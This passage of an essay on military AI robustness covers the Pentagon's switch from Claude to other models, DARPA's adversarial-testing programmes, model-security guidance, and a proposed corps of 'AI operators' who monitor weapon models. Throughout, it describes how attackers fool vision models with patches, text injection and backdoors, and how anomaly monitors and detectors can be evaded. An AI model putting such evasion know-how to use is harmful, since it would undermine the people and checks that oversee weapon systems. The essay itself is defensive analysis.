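The Pentagon then had to replace the model in wartime, for a reason unrelated to adversarial attacks. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 25 September an appeals court upheld the decision, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The term "supply chain risk" normally suggests hidden flaws or foreign influence, but this dispute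 was about contract terms.

Maven switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok within months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent on 10 September that the armed forces had moved about 90% of their classified work away from Anthropic. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, later said the change had zero operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir sells Maven, so Sankar had reason to play down any problems.

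Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now wants several. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose portal, in August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

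This protects the Pentagon if a supplier falls behind or leaves. It gives less protection against an enemy, because each model may still work alone. If Grok sorts one set of intercepted messages and ChatGPT another, an enemy who plants misleading text in the first set has to fool only Grok. The enemy can also practise on commercial versions of the same models, though insulation would reduce this problem.

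### Testing and official guidance

Armed forces can look for inherited weaknesses before an enemy does. DARPA announced its main research programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. GARD supported free software for testing defences and a set of test photographs called APRICOT.

Anneliese Braunegg and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE made APRICOT by printing 60 adversarial patches, placing them in public and taking more than 1,000 photographs of them. The patches were designed to make three publicly available object detectors report objects that were not there. The researchers found that attacks are hard to sustain when angle, distance and light vary, but some patches worked, occasionally even on a detector they were not designed for. This agrees with the mixed results for printed patterns filmed from above. Neither GARD nor anyone else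 has produced a general defence.

Laboratory tests may also overlook simple tricks. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA exercise in which engineers spent days training a robot to detect approaching US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. None needed the model's weights. The exercise was a good adaptive test because the Marines knew what they had to fool and could choose their own methods.

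DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to make tests of this kind routine. DARPA wants a permanent team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions, using physical patterns, electronic interference and cyberattacks as well as purely digital methods. The programme's announcement includes no findings about how often such attacks succeed, so GARD's published work is the better evidence for now.

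Official guidance covers the handling of models and data in more detail than how models behave under attack. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the NSA and partner agencies, recommends checking hashes and digital signatures, testing models from outside sources in a secure environment before use, and keeping model weights in protected hardware. *AI Data Security* (2025), from several of the same agencies, also advises recording where training data came from and detecting changes to it.

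A signature proves that an army has received the file the developer sent. It would catch a corrupted copy from an impostor, but not a backdoor the developer had unknowingly trained into the model. Protected hardware is more useful for drones because it may delay an enemy who captures one and wants to design attacks on its model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US Congress to go further and require tests before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to demonstrate robustness, among other qualities, and list their systems' known failures and suitable uses. Testing before the award is sensible because officials find it harder to reject a system that soldiers already depend on. But the results can mislead if the tests use only weak attacks, as they did for the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated.

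### AI operators

Feldman and Dant returned to the problem in 2024 with Harry Dreany of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. Their paper, *War Elephants*, proposes a new military job, the AI operator, based on the mahout who controlled a war elephant while soldiers fought from its back. A soldier would command the weapons while the operator looked after the models inside them. If a model behaved oddly, the operator could replace it with another, switch it off, or fall back on ordinary rule-based software.

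The operators would watch displays of the activity inside each network and compare the answers of several models running at the same time. If jamming cut them off from the weapons, AI "proxies" trained by observing the operators would take over. If the same anomaly appeared in a large share of the weapons, all of them would stop fighting. A separate set of fixed rules could withdraw weapons that had gone too long without supervision.

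This would work best against a failure that affects many weapons at once. Suppose each of 20 drones has a monitor that gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and the group stops fighting if at least five monitors raise an alarm at the same time. If the false alarms are independent, the group stops by mistake in about 1.4 of every million checks. If an enemy's pattern fools all 20 drones and sets off each monitor 60% of the time, the group stops in more than 99.9% of cases, even though each monitor alone misses the pattern 40% of the time.

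The rule doesn't help if only one drone sees a bus painted to look like a tank. False alarms are also unlikely to be independent in practice, because smoke or snow would disturb every camera in the area. An enemy who knew the rule could light fires to stop the drones from fighting. *War Elephants* describes an ancient equivalent, when the defenders of Megara drove burning pigs at the besiegers' elephants and the elephants fled.

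An operator might not notice a careful attack even with a display of the encoder's output, because the targeted attack on encoders gives an altered picture nearly the same embedding as a genuine picture of something else. Earlier layers might show more, but an attacker can try to make those look normal too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found ways past all ten of the detection methods they examined. Comparing several models is more promising, provided that the attack fools only some of them.

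Time is another difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that human supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions", because people have only seconds to judge what a machine proposes and tend to trust the machine. The group recommends that the law give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to notice that two models disagree, but it is hardly enough to interpret a map of a network's internal activity. The AI proxies are faster, but they are also neural networks, so an enemy may learn to fool them.

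*War Elephants* reports no experiment with operators, so it is unknown how many attacks they would notice. Operators would probably not have prevented the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare cites, intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. A model behaves normally when it correctly reads an outdated map, so somebody has to check the map itself.

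### Effects on the two dangers

Few of these measures do much about both dangers.

| Measure | Repurposing of a public vision model | Inherited weaknesses in an army's own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Discourage lawful companies, not armed groups | No effect |
| Account checks | No effect after download | Can limit practice attacks on online models |
| Export controls | Can delay access to unpublished models only | Make it harder for an enemy to get closed weights to study |
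| Limits on satellite images | Hinder users who depend on others' satellites | No effect |
| Removing personal data | Little effect, since the operator supplies the photograph | Little effect |
| Traceability | No effect | Helps find tampered files, poisoned data and affected systems |
| Separate models | No effect | Deny an enemy the weights until a capture or leak, but may share flaws with public models |
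| Testing under attack | Can inform a decision not to publish | Finds flaws before an enemy does, if the testers adapt |
| AI operators | No effect | Can stop failures across many weapons, but may miss a single careful attack |

Once a hostile drone carries a repurposed model, defenders have to rely on measures that work regardless of its software, such as shooting the drone down or keeping the intended victim's movements secret.
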